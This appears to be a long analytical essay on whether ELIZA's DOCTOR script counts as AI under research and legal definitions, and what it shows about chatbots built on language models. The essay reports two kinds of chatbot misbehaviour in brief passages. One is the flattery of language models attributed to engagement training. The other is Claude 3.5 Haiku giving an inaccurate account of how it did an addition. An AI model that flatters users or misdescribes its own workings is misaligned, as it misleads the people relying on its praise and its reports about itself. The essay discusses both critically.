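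Weizenbaum described ELIZA in technical terms as "merely a translating processor", a term he took from the computer scientist Saul Gorn. A translating processor turns expressions in one language into corresponding expressions in another, even if it works only on their form. A compiler does this when it turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, and few people call a compiler AI. But Weizenbaum pointed out that a translating processor could also turn algebra problems in English into code for solving them, and he referred the reader to STUDENT, so his description also covers a standard example of AI.

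Techniques also spread between fields. Ordinary programs now use lists and recursion, and any text editor can search for patterns. If using these techniques were enough, much office software would count as AI. The case for ELIZA is stronger if the definition also requires that the techniques were part of AI research when the program was written, as ELIZA's were.

The table gives the verdict under each definition for ELIZA running DOCTOR and for the 1967 program that worked out areas.

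| Definition | ELIZA with DOCTOR | ELIZA of 1967 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the field begun at Dartmouth | Yes, as a borderline case | Yes | Conversation was one of the field's problems, but DOCTOR conceals its failures |
| Doing what takes intelligence in a person | For short stretches | Yes, on a narrow subject | DOCTOR's replies are sensible only when Weizenbaum foresaw the kind of remark |
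| Acting rationally | An agent, but hardly a rational one | To a small extent | DOCTOR doesn't choose replies by their likely effect |
| Acquiring new skills efficiently | No | Barely | Nearly all of its ability was built in |
| Using AI techniques | Yes | Yes | It processes symbols with hand-written rules |

### The gomoku article and the AI effect

Weizenbaum (1962) wrote in *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* that most people in AI had come to consider the search for such a definition "a sterile activity", at least for the time being. He was more interested in the observer, and credited Minsky with the suggestion that an activity will seem intelligent to someone who can't see how it produces its results. When observers begin to understand it, they often feel a little fooled and call the behavior "merely mechanical".

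Weizenbaum therefore proposed a mock measure of a programmer's success, which multiplies the share of observers fooled by how long they stay fooled. A program that fools 80 percent of observers for five minutes scores 4, and one that fools 20 percent for an hour scores 12. He added that the programs with the highest IQs must be those so complex that their own programmer loses track of them, either because they learn or because they are badly documented.

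The point behind the joke is fair, because a score like this doesn't depend only on the program. Losing the documentation raises the score and publishing an explanation lowers it, even if the program stays the same.

The rest of the article describes a strategy for gomoku, which a colleague, R. C. Shepardson, had programmed. Weizenbaum called the strategy simple but was struck by the program's "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". His 1966 article on ELIZA opens with a milder version of the same thought: "It is said that to explain is to explain away". He thinks this is especially true of AI. Once someone explains a program clearly, "its magic crumbles away", and the reader, thinking he could have written it himself, takes it off the shelf marked "intelligent". Weizenbaum thought few programs had ever needed explaining more than ELIZA, so he was trying to lower its score by his own measure.

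People tend to stop calling a program intelligent once they understand how it works, which is now called the AI effect. Turing had described this tendency by 1948. In a report that Gonçalves quotes, he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. One person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behavior, would not. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as judges, since experts would be biased against the machine.

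Writers also use the term for a different pattern, in which people think a task needs intelligence until a machine succeeds at it. Chess is the usual example. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force. ELIZA doesn't fit this pattern, because it never mastered conversation and nobody concluded from it that conversation takes no intelligence. Readers thought less of the program because of the explanation of how it worked.

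### Whether the demotion was a mistake

Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect, as though people overrate machines in one and underrate them in the other, but the two aren't quite symmetrical. A user who shows the ELIZA effect by definition credits the program with too much. Someone who stops calling a program intelligent after it has been explained may be making a mistake or correcting one.

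The evidence for the demotion is mostly observations by people who worked with computers, including Turing, Minsky and Weizenbaum, none of whom counted cases. There are also exceptions. Weizenbaum met users who still insisted that ELIZA understood them after he had explained how it worked, and chess programs have stayed in AI textbooks although anyone can read how they work. The tendency seems real, but it is hard to say how strong it is.

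The demotion is a mistake if it rests only on the fact that the program can be explained, because that alone doesn't show that something lacks intelligence. Human thought presumably has an explanation too, in terms of brain cells that don't think individually, and a complete account of those cells wouldn't show that people never think. "I could have written that" is no better as a reason, since a student may feel the same about a short and brilliant proof without that making the proof any worse.

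However, an explanation of how a program works can reveal a good reason to stop crediting it with an ability, because it may show that the program never had the ability its behavior suggested. An observer who knows how the program works can test this fairly easily by choosing harder cases and checking whether it can still do what impressed them.

STUDENT passes within its own domain. A reader who learns how it turns sentences into equations can find sentences it can't interpret, but it still solves the problems it interprets correctly. The gomoku program also passes if it plays well, because an opponent may be disappointed to learn how simple its strategy is and still lose the next game. Weizenbaum seems to have been unfair to programs like this, since their moves were real even though their spontaneity may have been an illusion. Shrager lists the gomoku player among programs that were more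 "intelligent" than ELIZA.

DOCTOR fails this test because the explanation shows that it lacks the ability that made it seem intelligent. Readers of the published conversation credit it with following what the user says, and above all with connecting the bullies to the boyfriend. But someone who knows about the program's counter can make it bring up the boyfriend after any remark without a keyword, such as "Tuesday". Readers who stopped calling it intelligent were therefore right, even if some did so for the bad reason that the program turned out to be simple.

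Weizenbaum applied the maxim "to explain is to explain away" to AI as a whole, which is too general. Explaining how a program works only dispels the impression that it has abilities it lacks.

ELIZA still counts as AI despite this. The shelf in Weizenbaum's article is marked "intelligent", and a program can belong to AI without being intelligent, as ELIZA does under the definitions based on techniques and on the field. Today some people also deny that ELIZA is "real" AI because language models converse so much better. They are applying a higher standard to a program whose workings were already known to its readers in 1966. They are free to do so, but they should explain why they chose that standard.

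### What Weizenbaum intended and where ELIZA belongs

Shrager says that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and concludes that it isn't an AI. Gonçalves similarly says that Weizenbaum wanted to see whether people would attribute intelligence to the simplest possible scripted machine. Reference works usually classify ELIZA as AI. The *Encyclopædia Britannica* includes it among the best-known early AI programs, and textbooks and histories commonly treat it as an example of symbolic AI.

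Shrager and the reference works disagree less than it seems. His claim is about Weizenbaum's purpose, while they classify ELIZA by its methods and its place in history. Shrager accepts most of what they rely on. He says that several main lines of AI's technical history met in ELIZA, and much of his article traces them.

Whether something belongs to a category sometimes depends on what its maker intended. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker meant to deceive, but bubble wrap is packing material even though its inventors were trying to make textured wallpaper. Under most of the definitions above, AI is more like packing material, because a program's techniques, behavior and ability to learn don't depend on why somebody wrote it. Intention matters more under two of the definitions. If AI means work on the field's problems, it helps to know what the program's author was working on.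 If it means acting rationally, the designer's purpose is the natural guide to what counts as a good outcome, so a program meant to study misunderstanding could succeed by causing it.

Even if intention decided whether a program counts as AI, Weizenbaum's was mixed. He wrote the 1966 article to strip ELIZA of its "aura of magic", but in it he also described a program he would like to build from ELIZA. If a man said that he wasn't married and later mentioned his wife, the new program would tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced. It would gradually build a picture of his beliefs and use it to detect contradictions, so that its conversations "would often turn into arguments". It would also learn something from each person it talked to. The Dartmouth group would have recognized these aims, and Weizenbaum noted that the psychologists Robert Abelson and J. D. Carroll had already taken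 important steps in this direction with their simulations of belief systems.

AI researchers then adopted the program through Cosell's Lisp version. Shrager regards this as a misinterpretation and a perfect irony, since Weizenbaum had wanted to study how people mistake such programs for something more. The researchers may well have misread his purpose, but they understood the methods, which they could see in the Lisp code and used in their own work.

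## Legal definitions of AI applied to a rule-based chatbot

If a company put ELIZA, running the unchanged 1966 DOCTOR script, on a public website open to users in Europe and the United States, the main AI and chatbot laws of the European Union, California and New York would probably require nothing of it as of December 2026. This assumes the company didn't use the program to deceive people for gain. The EU defines AI partly by how a system works, and DOCTOR probably fails the definition because people wrote all its rules. Other laws depend on what users experience, but most of them apply only to programs that already count as AI.

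### The EU definition, clause by clause

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates "AI systems", which it defines in Article 3(1). *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition into seven elements. The European Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, the month the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them in July.

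| Element | Does DOCTOR meet it? |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes |
| Designed to work with some autonomy | Yes, since nobody approves its replies one by one |
| May adapt after deployment | It doesn't adapt, but "may" makes this optional |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes, implicitly: to keep the user talking |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Disputed |
| Produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, content |
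| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Probably, since users may act on what they read |

DOCTOR meets the autonomy element. In the Commission's view, a system that needs a person to supply each input still meets this element if nobody controls the output or specifies it exactly. DOCTOR fills in its templates with the user's own words, so nobody specifies its replies exactly.

Recital 12 of the EU's AI Act, one of the numbered paragraphs before the Act's articles, explains the word "infers". It names two kinds of technique that enable a system to infer: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which use knowledge that people have encoded. It also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

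A lawyer arguing that DOCTOR is an AI system would rely on the knowledge-based techniques. The European Commission lists "sorting, searching, matching, chaining" among the operations such systems can use to reason. DOCTOR matches sentences with templates, and its links chain one keyword to another. The script also encodes the fact that a mother is a member of the family, and the program uses it to answer a remark about a mother with WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU. The Commission also cites a technical standard that defines inference as deriving conclusions from known premises, where a premise can be a rule or raw data.

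Almost any program applies rules to data, so this argument would leave the recital's exclusion with nothing to exclude. An opposing lawyer could point out that the exclusion describes DOCTOR exactly. The Commission also reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, when AI techniques are supposed to give the system its way of producing outputs, but Weizenbaum himself worked out how DOCTOR should reply. And the Commission excludes "basic data processing", by which it means following fixed rules without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage.

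However, the exclusion can't cover every system with human-written rules, because the Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, and specialists supplied their rules. The two positions fit together best if the test is whether a system draws conclusions from its rules. A diagnostic system can combine several symptoms and reach a diagnosis that nobody wrote down for that patient, whereas DOCTOR usually finds one template that fits and fills in the reply. On this reading, DOCTOR is probably not an AI system, but the 1967 ELIZA probably is, because it combined facts to work out the area of a ball.

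The guidelines don't support this reading consistently. The Commission also excludes "classical heuristics", and gives as an example a chess program that uses minimax, which looks ahead assuming that the opponent will always choose the best reply. Such a program finds moves its author never thought of, which is much closer to reasoning than anything DOCTOR does. If the chess program is excluded, DOCTOR must be too, but then it is hard to see why the medical systems are included. Elsewhere the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the ones it includes.

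The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also notes that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The company's main duty would be to tell users that they were dealing with a machine, unless it marketed DOCTOR as a medical device, which could bring in stricter rules.

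### The OECD and US federal definitions

The EU definition closely follows one that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, revised in 2023. In *What is AI?*, the OECD presents the memorandum explaining its definition and concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software. Unlike the EU, the memorandum does not exclude rules written by people. It covers systems "ranging from simple to complex" and allows a system's objectives to be implicit in its rules, as in a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." DOCTOR could therefore qualify as a very simple symbolic system.

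The OECD's description of symbolic AI gives some reason for doubt, though. Symbolic systems typically describe variables and how they are related, so a program about manufacturing might have variables for factories, workers and goods. DOCTOR has a tag for family words but contains nothing about how a mother is related to a sister. The OECD's example of a symbolic system is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its engineers gave it the rules of chess, but it found good moves mostly by reasoning about how the game might continue. DOCTOR has no comparable way of improving on what Weizenbaum gave it. Deep Blue also looked ahead much as a minimax program does. The OECD considers it AI, while the Commission excludes that kind of program under almost the same definition.

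The OECD definition is not itself a law, and the OECD expects that governments may have to narrow it for particular uses.

Congress enacted the main US federal definition of AI in 2021. It is in section 9401 of title 15, part of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), a chapter that organizes federal support for AI research. The definition's first sentence nearly matches the OECD's wording from before 2023, and covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. It omits "content", which the OECD added in 2023, so to show that a rule-based chatbot qualifies, a lawyer would have to argue that choosing a reply is a decision.

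The second sentence is a bigger obstacle for DOCTOR. It describes AI systems as using their inputs to perceive an environment, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and formulate options from those models. Reading a typed line might count as perceiving, but DOCTOR doesn't build a model from what it reads, unless a sentence split into numbered parts counts as one. The 1967 ELIZA comes closer, because it stored facts and calculated from them.

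An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (November 2026).

The federal definition has little effect on the company with the DOCTOR website, because the statutory chapter that contains it doesn't regulate chatbots. The definition matters when other rules use it, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked.

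### Laws that depend on what users experience

The laws in the next table are meant to protect people who talk to machines. Only the oldest applies whether or not the machine is AI.

| Law | Applies from | What it covers | Would it reach DOCTOR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot disclosure law | July 1, 2019 | Using a bot to mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote | Only if the company did this |
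| New York's AI companion law | November 5, 2025 | AI that simulates a continuing relationship | Probably not |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 1, 2026 | AI that can meet a user's social needs | Arguable, but probably not |
| The EU's duty to inform users | August 2, 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Only if DOCTOR "infers" |

California's bot law defines a bot as "an automated online account" on which a person makes none or almost none of the posts, according to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). The definition does not depend on how the bot produces its posts. If the company passed DOCTOR off as a human therapist to sell sessions, it would probably break this law, although it might argue that a chatbot on its own website isn't an "account". Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section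 17941*, the company could avoid liability by disclosing that the therapist was a bot.

The bot law wouldn't apply if the company offered DOCTOR free and let users think a person was replying, as long as it wasn't trying to sell anything or influence an election. For the same reason, the law wouldn't cover Weizenbaum's proposed experiment with a pretended human typist. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which proposed amending the law, stalled in committee.

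The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots. Its definition of AI uses the word "infer", like the EU's, but doesn't exclude rules written by people, so DOCTOR is more likely to count as AI under the California definition. To qualify as a companion chatbot, a system must also give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Bots used only for customer service are exempt.

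DOCTOR's replies depend on what the user types, and its printing I AM SORRY is at least one human-like feature. The listener who found ELIZA on a school computer in 1983 felt understood by it, which is some evidence that such a program can meet a social need. It is harder to show that DOCTOR can sustain a relationship, because it keeps nothing about a user after the conversation ends and can't recognize her on a second visit. She might still come back every evening, as people do to a diary, but only she would be sustaining the relationship.

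Legislators were probably not thinking of scripts like DOCTOR. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes companion chatbots as generative AI tools with "sophisticated speech-mimicking algorithms". But that description isn't in the statute, and a court could decide that the statute's broader wording covers a simpler program.

If it did, the company would have to tell users that the chatbot isn't human whenever a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Jones and Bergen's judges usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, but they were looking for one. Someone who came to the site hoping for a counselor would be less suspicious.

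Even if nobody was misled, the operator would have a second duty, to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. DOCTOR has no such protocol. Under the published script, it would answer a user whose first remark was "I want to die" with WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT TO DIE.

Adding keywords such as DIE, with a very high rank and a reply that gives a hotline number, would not be enough. If a user typed "My mother is well, but I want to die", the program would stop at the comma and ask about the user's family. It would also miss any wording the script's author hadn't foreseen. A filter trained on examples would probably catch more of these messages, but if the company used one to comply with California's law, the learned component would almost certainly make the whole system AI under the EU Act.

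California has since added stricter rules for children. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the new law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. The law keeps the 2025 definition of a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), so whether it covers DOCTOR is equally unclear. From July 1, 2027, operators that admit children must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day.

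They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, or that a special relationship gives it a certain understanding of the child. This California rule comes close to regulating the ELIZA effect directly. DOCTOR's reply I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED could violate it if a court took "sorry" as a claim to have an emotion, though the company could fix this by deleting one line of the script.

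New York's law is somewhat narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that, unlike California's, it refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to prompt the user unasked. DOCTOR stores a few remarks during a conversation and may bring one up later, as it did after the user typed "Bullies." But it prints only in response to what the user types, and it doesn't retain the user's history between conversations. Woebot, which checks in with users regularly, fits the description much better.

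In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. This guards against mistaking a program for a person, as some people did with ELIZA in the 1960s. The duty covers only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that "infer" how to generate outputs. If DOCTOR doesn't "infer", the company could let European users believe that a person was typing the replies without breaching this article, though general rules against misleading consumers might still apply.

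### Why a law may draw the line elsewhere

A researcher can count DOCTOR as AI because of its techniques, and a court can hold that it is not an AI system, without either being wrong, because they are classifying it for different purposes. Similarly, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, although botanists class them as fruit.

Researchers define AI to group things that are worth studying together, so including a borderline program does little harm. A legal definition, however, determines who has to pay for risk assessments, audits and lawyers. If the EU had included every program that follows written rules, the AI Act would cover payroll software and telephone menus. Companies also need to know in advance whether a law applies to them, and *Recital 12* of the Act lists legal certainty as one of its aims, along with agreement between countries.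 The Commission's treatment of chess programs and expert systems doesn't serve legal certainty well, but the EU still had good reason to exclude some rule-based programs.

There is also a safety argument for treating DOCTOR more lightly, since its operator can read the whole script before anyone uses it and find the reply to "I want to die" in a few minutes. Rules that require extensive testing make more sense for systems whose behavior nobody can work out by reading them. The OECD similarly notes that a simple system can still carry risk, but that its safety may be easier to show.

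These reasons are much weaker when a law is meant to protect people from a false belief or a dangerous reply. Someone who confides in a chatbot because she thinks it is a human counselor is equally mistaken whether its replies come from templates or a trained network, and a suicidal user needs the hotline number just as much in either case. California's 2019 law has the better definition for this purpose because it depends only on whether a person is behind the account, but the law covers only sales and elections. Legislators could combine its definition of a bot with the disclosure and crisis duties of the 2025 law, and keep the exemptions for customer service and similar uses. The company with the DOCTOR website could meet the disclosure duty by adding one sentence at the top of the page, but the crisis protocol would take substantial work.

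## What ELIZA does and does not show about chatbots built on language models

ELIZA's DOCTOR script seemed to at least some of its users to understand them, but it didn't. This shows that a chatbot can seem to understand without understanding. People often cite ELIZA to argue that today's chatbots, which are built on language models, understand nothing either. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the fact that one program gave a false impression of understanding is no reason to think that another program does.

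ELIZA does affect how much an impression of understanding is worth as evidence. Let U mean that a program understands its users and I that it gives them the impression of doing so. Bayes' rule then says

odds of U after the impression = odds of U before × P(I | U) / P(I | not U)

Suppose someone at first thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a chatbot understands, and that a program that understood would seem to do so 90 percent of the time. If programs without understanding gave that impression only 5 percent of the time, getting it from the chatbot would raise the chance to 82 percent. ELIZA suggests that they give it more often than that. If they gave it 60 percent of the time, the chance would rise only to 27 percent. If both kinds of program gave it equally often, the impression would not be evidence for or against understanding, and the chance would stay at 20 percent.

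*LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people rely on such impressions because, for most of history, only people produced open-ended, meaningful language. It was therefore reasonable to treat fluent, responsive language as the sign of a mind. A lasting impression may also be better evidence than a first one. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but survives with language models. The same overview warns, however, that better performance might simply strengthen the ELIZA effect.

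The case against DOCTOR rests on its script and on replies that stay the same when the user mentions that her mother has died, not on an analogy. A case against language models would need the same two kinds of evidence, about how they work and how their replies change. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) holds that ChatGPT encourages users to misunderstand what it can do, but that it isn't a simple system like ELIZA. The paper adds that any two things are alike in some respects, so an analogy between ChatGPT and ELIZA must rest on a similarity that matters to understanding.

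### What today's chatbots share with ELIZA

ELIZA most visibly resembles chatbots built on language models in its conversational format. *The Limits of Computation* points out that developers had used GPT-3 to continue all sorts of text, but OpenAI chose a chatbot when it launched ChatGPT in 2022.

Chatbots built on language models also resemble ELIZA in going along with the user. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) connects DOCTOR's acceptance of whatever users typed with the flattery that language models are now notorious for. It argues that training for engagement has taught chatbots to use "masterplots", familiar storylines that keep a conversation going. This is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's praise, but a weaker reason to think the program isn't following what the user says, because fitting someone's troubles into a suitable story requires picking up some of the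 details.

The science writer James Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, thinks the ELIZA effect is now "rampant across the land". He was reviewing *Inventing ELIZA*, a history by eight members of Team ELIZA, together with a new book by Sherry Turkle. The review ran in *The New York Review of Books* in November 2026, according to Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026). ELIZA's designer, Weizenbaum, published an article to destroy the program's aura of magic, and *Inventing ELIZA* credits him with facing the moral question of how far machines should be able to influence their users. Gleick complains that technology companies no longer ask this question because influence makes money. Character.AI, for example, promotes the aura of magic by advertising chatbots that "hear you, understand you, and remember you".

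Gleick is less careful about the history. He writes that Weizenbaum's secretary "knew perfectly well how ELIZA worked", but Weizenbaum claimed only that she surely knew it was a program. Gleick's commercial point, the strongest part of his case, doesn't depend on her. But it is about what companies do with people's tendency to respond socially to chatbots, which they could exploit whether or not the chatbots understood anyone.

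Suchman argues, without relying on impressions, that the capacities people use to make themselves intelligible to each other can't be reduced to the digital input a computer needs to compute anything. If she is right, a larger model trained on more text would still lack those capacities. She also wants to demystify these systems and draw attention to the people and economic interests behind them, without belittling what the systems can do.

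It is hard to say what a chatbot would have to fail at to show that Suchman is right. DOCTOR answers "No, I meant my sister" with a question about being negative, but a current chatbot normally accepts the correction and continues talking about the sister. Suchman could reply that people in a room also point at things and notice each other's hesitations. But people who know each other only through letters can't do that, and they often understand each other well. She would then have to say that letter writers draw on lives spent in a shared world, which is Weizenbaum's 1976 argument about socialization.

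### Whether language models get lost as ELIZA did

Shrager made a claim that is easier to test in a footnote of April 2024. He wrote that language models can briefly appear to understand, but are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" once the user changes direction or refers to something earlier. He argued that this happens because they have no explicit representation of meaning, only relationships among words buried in a network.

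A year later, Laban and Hayashi (2025) reported a similar-sounding result in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models six kinds of task, such as writing code. A model either got the whole instruction at once or got the details from a simulated user over several messages, as people do when they are still working out what they want. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the details arrived gradually, and models that went wrong tended not to recover.

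However, a program must be able to do a task before its performance on it can fall, and DOCTOR couldn't write code even from complete instructions. Laban and Hayashi also found that most of the fall was in reliability, with a smaller loss in what the models could do at their best.

Two later papers suggest that the models had the ability but failed to use it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attributed the fall in performance to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, and reduced the fall considerably by addressing that gap. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models that received details message by message to match the same models when they saw all the details at once. After training, the models reached 92 to 100 percent of their performance on complete instructions.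 The training used no stronger model, so it mainly helped them use abilities they already had.

Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that even the leading models still did worse when they received details gradually. So Shrager's remark was partly right, but "as lost as ELIZA" is far too strong. It also seems inconsistent with the rest of his article, where he calls interpretation the core of intelligence and says that ELIZA had no machinery for it, while systems built on neural networks do interpret, though the structures they use are diffuse. By his own account, then, language models differ from ELIZA in the respect he considers most important.

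### What researchers have found inside a language model

Nobody wrote a language model's patterns, so researchers can't read them the way they can read the DOCTOR script. Interpretability researchers try to work them out by recording the activity inside a model, changing part of it and seeing how the output changes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would work out that the state is Texas, then answer Austin. The researchers found internal patterns that stood for Texas, although the word wasn't in the sentence. When they replaced these with the patterns for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had evidently used the intermediate fact, although the researchers also found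 a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, presumably a memorized association.

They also had the model write the second line of a rhyming couplet after a first line that ended in "grab it". A pattern for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and the line ended in that word. When they suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". A language model produces one token at a time, but here it had something like a plan for the line's last word.

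DOCTOR arguably has an intermediate category too, since removing the tag FAMILY from MOTHER would also change the program's replies. But DOCTOR can use the tag only to choose from a list of four replies. The language model combined its pattern for Texas with a request for a capital, and it could do the same with California. This is more like the 1967 ELIZA, which combined the fact that a globe is a sphere with a formula for area. However, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's method for combining them, and the language model covers far more subjects.

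These findings are limited because the researchers worked with a simplified stand-in for the model, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic also has an interest in how people see its models. Searle would say that a pattern for Texas is one more symbol in the Chinese room. But the experiments do count against the narrower claim that a language model strings words together without representing anything the words refer to.

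One result gives people reason to be cautious about chatbots' descriptions of themselves. To add 36 and 59, the model used one process to estimate the size of the answer and another to get the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its reply instead described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some evidence of what language models can do doesn't depend on people's impressions of them. For example, the program Lean checks whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the steps before it. Who wrote the proof and how confident it sounds don't affect the result.

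*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions several recent achievements of AI, including a gold-medal performance in the world finals of a university programming contest, formally verified progress on the equations of fluid flow, and a reported Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

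Weizenbaum's joke about scoring programmers by how many observers they fool, and for how long, does not apply to a checked proof. Mathematicians still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant, but this is much less work than checking the proof. Programmers also could not have stored the answer beforehand, as they did in Block's imaginary machine, when nobody had a proof to store.

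Some systems work partly by generating a vast number of attempts and using Lean to reject the bad ones. But almost no sequence of symbols is a proof of anything interesting, so the program also has to propose steps that are likely to help, which is a large part of what mathematicians do.

Whether this amounts to understanding depends on the standard. In 1967, Weizenbaum described understanding as understanding well enough for a purpose. By that standard, a system that proves the theorem it was asked to prove has understood the request. This doesn't show that the same system understands what a grieving user means when she writes about her mother, which would need a separate test.

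### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues mention these achievements because the same models still fail at things most people find easy. In one of their questions, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Their test has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related questions. They asked 18 models each question six times, then calculated how likely each model was to get all 16 answers right if it tried every question in a family four times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure.

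If a model's mistakes were random, a success rate of 97 percent would produce 16 correct answers in a row only 61 percent of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster on certain questions. Many of those questions involve pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

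People make mistakes on these questions too. Individuals answered 91 percent correctly on the one question they saw from each family, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped any family whose question fewer than three in four people could solve. The selection put the models at a disadvantage, because at least one model had failed each question (mostly older versions than the 18 in the final test). Nobody has measured how often a person would get all 16 right.

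DOCTOR fails in a different way. Because it is deterministic, it is perfectly consistent, however bad its replies. Its best and worst performance on this test would both be about zero. A language model that gets a question right five times and wrong the sixth can do the task, but not reliably. That may not help someone who needed the sixth answer, especially as a language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. When DOCTOR replies WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG, the user can at least tell that something has gone wrong.

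Lists of what chatbots can't do also go out of date quickly. The website for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, used to say that ordinary people beat every model on the test, but that claim is now crossed out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models reach the top of the scale within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. Anyone who says that chatbots can't do something should therefore give the model and the date.

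### Dawkins, Claude and consciousness

Evidence that a program understands its users isn't automatically evidence that it is conscious. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins (2026) closely linked the two in *When Dawkins met Claude*, an essay for UnHerd, where he proposed that the longer and more searching the interrogation a machine survives, the more convinced we should be that it is conscious. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrote him a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a challenge Turing had suggested in 1950, and then others in the styles of Keats and the famously bad poet William McGonagall. Dawkins asked what more it could take to convince people.

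After a day of conversation, he asked Claude what it was like to be Claude. Claude replied that it didn't know whether it had an inner life. He also gave it the text of a novel he was writing, and its response moved him so much that he typed, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

Gleick calls this a delusion and identifies it as the ELIZA effect. But that name fits only if Claude lacks what Dawkins credited it with, which is the point in dispute. Dawkins also writes that he forgets he is talking to a machine and worries about trying its patience. This part of his account doesn't describe a false belief, and it resembles how Woebot's users felt about a program they knew was a chatbot. Dawkins went further than they did by drawing a conclusion from his reaction.

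Dawkins has better evidence that Claude understands than that it is conscious. The novel was unfinished, so Claude couldn't have been repeating what critics had written about it. Dawkins could have changed a chapter to see whether the comments changed, and submitted a bad novel to see whether it got the same praise. Neither test would have shown whether it is like anything to be Claude. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Dawkins of confusing intelligence with consciousness. In *Dawkins*, a short notice of his own reply, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) calls the chatbot "just all talk".

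By November Dawkins was less sure. In *Dawkins’s leap of faith*, an interview for the magazine *Prospect*, Peter Hoskin asked him whether he still believed that Claude was conscious. "I don't know," he said, adding that he had perhaps foolishly stuck his neck out. But he still asked skeptics who accept that some future machine might be conscious what that machine could do, beyond what Claude already does, to convince them.

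If a chatbot can only talk, perhaps nothing it says could show that it is conscious. The evidence might have to come from how the machine works. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses such evidence to estimate the probability that a system is conscious from several theoretical standpoints. The researchers included ELIZA to check whether the standpoints more favorable to language models would favor any program that behaved in a slightly human way. None of them favored ELIZA, and its probability fell from an assumed starting value of one in six to 3 percent or lower from every standpoint. ELIZA is more useful here as a control than as an analogy, because a method that classified DOCTOR as conscious would clearly be a bad one.

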